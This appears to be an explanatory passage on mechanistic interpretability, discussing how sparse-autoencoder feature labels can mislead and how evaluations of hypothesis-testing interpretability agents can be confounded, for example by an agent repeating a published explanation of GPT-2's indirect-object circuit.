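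*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats every feature description as a hypothesis and separates claims that a single label can blur. A feature labelled "positive sentiment" may be active on favourable reviews, increasing its activation may make the model write more favourably, or the model may use it to classify reviews as favourable or not. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. The survey also recommends testing labels on difficult negative examples, which are texts that closely resemble those that activate the feature but shouldn't activate it themselves. For "positive sentiment", one example might be a sarcastic review full of praise.

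Researchers can miss some errors if they examine only one feature at a time. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to respond to a concept but has arbitrary exceptions that activate a different feature. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. Tests with Chicago, Denver and Boston would all support the label "American cities". A researcher would have to test New York, or check which other features it activates, to notice the exceptions.

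A label may also be accurate only in the language of the texts that suggested it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests published labels across languages, scripts and rewordings. It cites earlier evidence that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its own script activates a largely different set of features. If a feature responds to a greeting in one script but not in the other, "greetings" is too broad a label, even if the label predicts the feature's activations perfectly in English.

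### Agents that form and test hypotheses

In 2023, OpenAI said it wanted language models eventually to form, test and revise hypotheses as human researchers do. By 2026, several groups were building agents (programs in which a language model decides what to do next) to do parts of this work. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), automated methods are increasingly able to find the parts of a network that matter for a task, but explaining what those parts do still largely requires people. Existing benchmarks also mostly test whether a method finds the right parts. In Brooks's terms, an agent that only finds the parts has located the relevant lines of a program without binding them to a hypothesis.

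*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines an agent that designs experiments on a circuit's components and uses the results to refine its hypotheses. The agent's explanations seemed to agree with those published by human researchers, but closer examination revealed problems with the evaluation that this agreement had hidden. The problems arise because the agent's answers are open-ended, can vary between runs, and often can't be checked against an established correct answer.

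There are at least two reasons to distrust such agreement, and a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads in a small version of GPT-2 illustrates both. The circuit helps GPT-2 complete sentences like "Ann and Raj went out, and Raj gave a book to" with "Ann". If a language model was trained on the published explanation of this circuit, it could describe the heads correctly without learning anything from its experiments. The published explanation may also be incomplete, since Shlegeris described Redwood Research's results from testing this circuit as mediocre. An agent that reproduced the explanation perfectly would then reproduce its omissions too.

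*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes evaluating agents by whether the components they group are functionally similar, which doesn't depend on a human explanation. This could reveal that an agent has grouped two attention heads that do different things, but it would miss a wrong description of two heads that are similar. Researchers could test the descriptions on a new network whose weights they had set by hand, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curve detection. They would then know the right answer, and the agent could not have read it anywhere. However, a network built by hand would probably be much tidier than a trained one.
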